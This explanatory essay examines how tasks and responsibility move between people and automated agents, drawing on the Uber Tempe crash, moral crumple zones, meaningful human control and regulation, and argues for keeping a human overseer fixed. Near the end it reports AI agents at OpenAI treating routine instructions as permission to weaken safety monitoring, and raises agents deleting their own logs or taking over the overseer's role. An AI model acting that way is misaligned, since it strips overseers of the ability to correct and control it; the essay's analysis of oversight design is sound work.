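A person can lose only a skill they once had. As agents take on longer and more specialised jobs, more of their supervisors will never have had the skills those jobs require. Suppose an agent has spent six hours rewriting a company's payroll program, and the manager who assigned the job can't write code. If the agent goes wrong, the manager can't take over the way a driver takes back the wheel.

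Even a good programmer would struggle to step in. If the agent has made 600 changes and each takes a minute to understand, catching up will take ten hours, longer than the job has lasted. Takeover times from driving research are of little use here, because the programmer has to reconstruct a long chain of decisions that somebody else made, and has more than a few seconds to do it. The agent also may not ask for help in the first place, since Trinh and colleagues found that agents often failed to notice that they lacked information.

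The manager can stop the agent, return to an earlier version, change the goal or bring in a competent programmer. Each of these needs preparation. Stopping is safe only if the program still works with the agent's task half finished. Going back requires a saved version that somebody has checked. If the agent pauses every hour for tests and saves the result, a failure loses at most an hour's work, and the manager can go back without understanding the 100 changes made since. Bringing in a programmer helps only if one is available and the agent has left a usable record, much as a pilot returning from a break gets a briefing.

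Nuclear plants use a version of this. The NRC reports that NuScale's general guidance for a crew with a serious problem was to put the plant in a safe condition, which usually means shutting it down. Operators then have to recognise that something is wrong and know how to make the plant safe, both of which are much easier to practise than running the plant as well as the automation does.

This works because a reactor can shut down and a company can pay its staff from last month's program. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a robotic surgeon can't always stop in the middle of an operation. Such work needs either a person who can do the job, is close enough to take over and is in good enough practice to succeed, or a second machine that can bring the task to a safe end. If neither is available, naming a person as the backup adds no protection, though it may well determine whom people blame.

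## Who is answerable when roles change hands

A person who hands a task to a machine can also hand over the authority to carry it out, but responsibility stays with people, because nobody can fine, sue or imprison a route planner. If the software drives vehicle seven into the lost hiker, the hiker's family will want answers from the operator, the commander or the company that supplied the software.

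When two pilots trade the controls, some responsibility moves too. The pilot now flying is responsible for flying the aircraft, while the captain remains responsible for the flight as a whole. When a person and a machine trade roles, only the task and the authority move, so the person can be blamed for something they no longer control.

### Answering for a machine's work

Human-factors engineers use the term "authority-responsibility mismatch" for cases where one party has the authority to do a task and another is responsible for the outcome. Mismatches are common, since every manager answers for work that other people do. But the responsible party has to monitor the task and whoever is doing it, and sometimes step in.

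A list of who does which task leaves out this extra work. Feigh and Pritchett call it teamwork in *Requirements for effective function allocation* and count it as part of each member's load. Suppose the software patrols with twelve vehicles and the operator is answerable for all of them. The list would give the operator no patrol work, but checking each vehicle for five seconds every two minutes would take up half the shift.

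To answer for a vehicle, the operator must know its position, what it will do next, whether anything has happened that the software has no data on, and how much time is left to stop it.

Engineers working on highly automated cars have proposed a rule for keeping these things in line:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over more than they are able to control, or be answerable for more than they have authority over. Being able to control something requires time and information as well as skill. A machine always meets the second condition because it has no responsibility, but a person doesn't meet it if they still answer for everything after a machine has taken over most of the control.

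Designers sometimes deliberately give people authority that exceeds their ability. HAVEit, a European research project, let drivers override the car's emergency manoeuvres even when they would have reacted too slowly to control the car themselves. It did so because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether a person should have final authority depends on the context, since human capabilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility.

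### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The software had been driving for 19 minutes. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. She had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

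The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events almost to the hundredth of a second.

| Time before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
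| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Changes the classification repeatedly, discarding her earlier movements each time | Still looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Predicts a collision, but holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
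| 0.02 seconds | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the operator had to notice the emergency unaided. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second while neither the software nor the operator braked for Herzberg. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, but drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator had needed 0.7 seconds just to look up.

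The operator also had no way to see who was supposed to brake, because that depended on a calculation inside the software. If moderately hard braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the software would brake. Otherwise, it would only slow the car gradually, and any emergency braking was up to the operator.

Yet an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that an operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and Vasquez had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. The NTSB named this failure to monitor as the probable cause.

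They also found that Uber had contributed to the collision through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Its software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

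About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car. It rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the year before the crash. The investigators also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

The NTSB identifies causes but does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors considered criminal liability separately. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving detailed reasons, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

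Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The Independent reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator's duty began with the trip, and by the investigators' estimate an attentive operator would have had more than an instant to respond. The law journal article raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The difficulty of doing so would be a strong defence if the duty had begun with the alert.

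### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the nearest operator protects the reputation of the technology.

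Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from a tank and got it wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

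The rules for a machine can make a person answerable for a failure before it happens. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can be at fault under the certification. Any allocation that gives the machine a list of tasks and the person "everything else" has the same effect, because whatever nobody planned for becomes the person's job.

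Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer and the software. The technicians had no way to detect the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident is publicised at once and the operator had at least some visible part in it. A few well-chosen cases can't show how often moral crumple zones occur.

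Tempe fits the idea only in part. Vasquez chose to watch a phone and had a real chance to prevent the death, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had decided that the car would not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable, that no second person would be watching and that hardly anyone would check the video. Only Vasquez was convicted, although the people who made those decisions had more control over how safe the job was.

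### What counts as meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate over autonomous weapons. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that lawyers still dispute its meaning, but that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have developed a framework for it. Their framework sets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

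A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and would change if those reasons or the facts changed. A good success rate doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

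Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its commander will answer for it, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, then nobody meets both requirements.

Uber's software failed at tracking because it was not designed to anticipate a person crossing away from a crosswalk, which is an obvious reason to slow down. It did respond to another human reason, the wish to avoid needless hard braking, and the framework does not settle whose reasons should count. The case for tracing seems stronger, since Uber had taught Vasquez about the software's limits, but under the framework it also matters whether people can do their part in practice. Vasquez was alone, at night, on a route already completed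 73 times with the software driving.

Fixed roles make tracing easier because the designer can name a responsible person for every task before the work starts. But naming someone is not enough, since roles were also fixed on paper in the Tempe case. Fixed roles can also weaken tracking. If only the software may steer vehicle seven, the vehicle can't respond to the news about the hiker.

When tasks can move between people and agents but people stay in command, an operator who receives new information can take the controls or redirect the vehicle. This improves tracking but makes tracing harder, because the operator has to understand every arrangement the team might use and know which one currently applies.

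Full interchange is the hardest arrangement to reconcile with tracing. If software may take command whenever it calculates that it should, somebody must have understood beforehand when it would do so and what might follow. The framework doesn't require anyone to be steering at the time. Engineers could meet the requirement for the fighter system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground, because they fixed and tested its trigger. But nobody can have that understanding of an agent that is free to take command in situations no one has foreseen.

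### Announce, accept and log

Supporters of flexible roles can reply that the trouble comes from silent transfers. If the team announces, accepts and logs every transfer, each member knows who holds a task now, and investigators can find out who held it earlier.

In HAVEit's cars, the software gave up control only when it had clear evidence that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and force on the steering or a pedal. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop. This design prevents the dangerous case in which the software has given up control but the driver believes the car is still in control.

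A useful log has to cover the ways responsibility can go wrong. *Models for responsibility assignment* lists six, starting with a critical task that nobody has been given. It also mentions people who did not realise a job was theirs or had no time to do it. The table shows an invented log entry for the base-defence station and what the same log would have contained for emergency braking at Tempe.

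| Log entry | Vehicle seven | Emergency braking at Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Task that moves | Steering to the north gate | Braking hard enough to reduce the impact |
| From and to | Software to operator | Software to operator |
| Reason or rule | The operator asked for it | The software could no longer prevent a collision within its braking limit |
| Announcement | 21:14:05, with speed, fuel and a warning of flooding | A tone 0.2 seconds before impact |
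| Acceptance | 21:14:09, by voice and by a hand on the controls | A hand on the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact |
| Time left to act | 40 seconds until the flooded stretch | Almost none |
| If nobody accepts | The vehicle stops | The car slows gradually |
| Authority that stays put | The commander can still cancel the trip | Uber still sets the braking rules |
| Who answers | The operator for the steering, the commander for the trip | Not stated in advance |

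The log can't make anyone able to do the task. Uber's car recorded its own behaviour in great detail, which helped investigators but did not prevent Herzberg's death. Operators can also start accepting handovers by reflex. If each of twelve vehicles offers the operator five handovers an hour, one arrives every minute on average, and spending ten seconds on each would take up a sixth of the shift. If the operator starts accepting them unread, the log will still record every acceptance, even though the operator is no longer in control.

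A log that recorded only the acceptance would make it easier to blame the last person to press a button. The log should therefore also record how much time and information that person had, and the decisions that shaped the job. One of the most important transfers at Tempe took place months before the crash, when Uber gave one operator the work of two. An entry for that change would name the manager who approved it and give the evidence that one person could do both jobs.

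When a role is transferred too quickly for anyone to accept it, the log should record who approved the rule behind the transfer, how they tested that rule, and every time the system used it.

### What regulators require

The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls the Act the first legal framework on AI. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is similar to the engineers' rule about ability, authority and responsibility.

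These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027, without changing their content. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time.

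The Act allows tasks to move between people and machines, as long as people can still oversee the system. It may also apply to the software that moves the tasks. Its list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, so an employer whose software reassigns work when an employee slows down could have to arrange for people to oversee the software. High-risk systems must also log events automatically. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the base-defence station.

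European aviation guidance addresses the difference between fixed and changing roles more directly. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguished cooperation, in which an AI system helps a person according to a division of tasks set in advance, from collaboration, in which the two share an understanding of the situation and can change the division in real time. The guidance sets further requirements for collaborative systems, which have to support that shared understanding, and it keeps the person able to oversee the system and step in.

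The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A machine could choose and attack targets within limits that people had set, without a person approving every shot. Operators had to have clear ways to switch functions on and off, and the people who authorised, directed or operated a weapon had to follow the laws of war. These rules let a great deal of authority move to the machine. But "appropriate" leaves room for disagreement, and a commander who exercises judgement when launching a weapon may have no control over it an hour later.

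### The overseer's role

An overseer watches an agent, can stop it and decides how much authority it has. If the transfer of any other role goes badly, the overseer can reverse it, but once the agent takes over the overseer's role, nobody is left with the authority to take it back. This is a reason to keep the overseer's role fixed even in a team where all other roles are interchangeable.

An agent is also a poor check on itself, because it may miss mistakes for the same reason that it made them. Suppose it makes ten harmful mistakes. A separate overseer who catches 80% of them lets two through, but if the agent checks its own work and catches only 20%, eight get through. A second copy of the same software may do little better than the agent itself.

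The role can also change hands without anyone deciding to transfer it. ABC News reported in October 2026 that AI agents at OpenAI had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

The main objection is that people are bad at monitoring, and the Tempe crash supports it. But a machine can do much of the watching without holding the overseer's authority. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and installed a camera system that detects when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds, alerts the operator at once, and sends a report to a supervisor. The camera system is separate from the software that drives, and a person still decides what to do about the report.

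An overseer may also faint or lose contact. The agent then needs enough authority to keep things safe, but not to change its own limits. Another person can take over oversight.

Keeping a person in this role will slow some teams down, since an agent may take thousands of actions in the time a person needs to review ten. The overseer can let the agent take most actions without approval and require it only for changes to the agent's authority, monitoring or log. This approval has to be separate from the agent's ordinary instructions, so that an order to free up disk space never allows the agent to delete its log.
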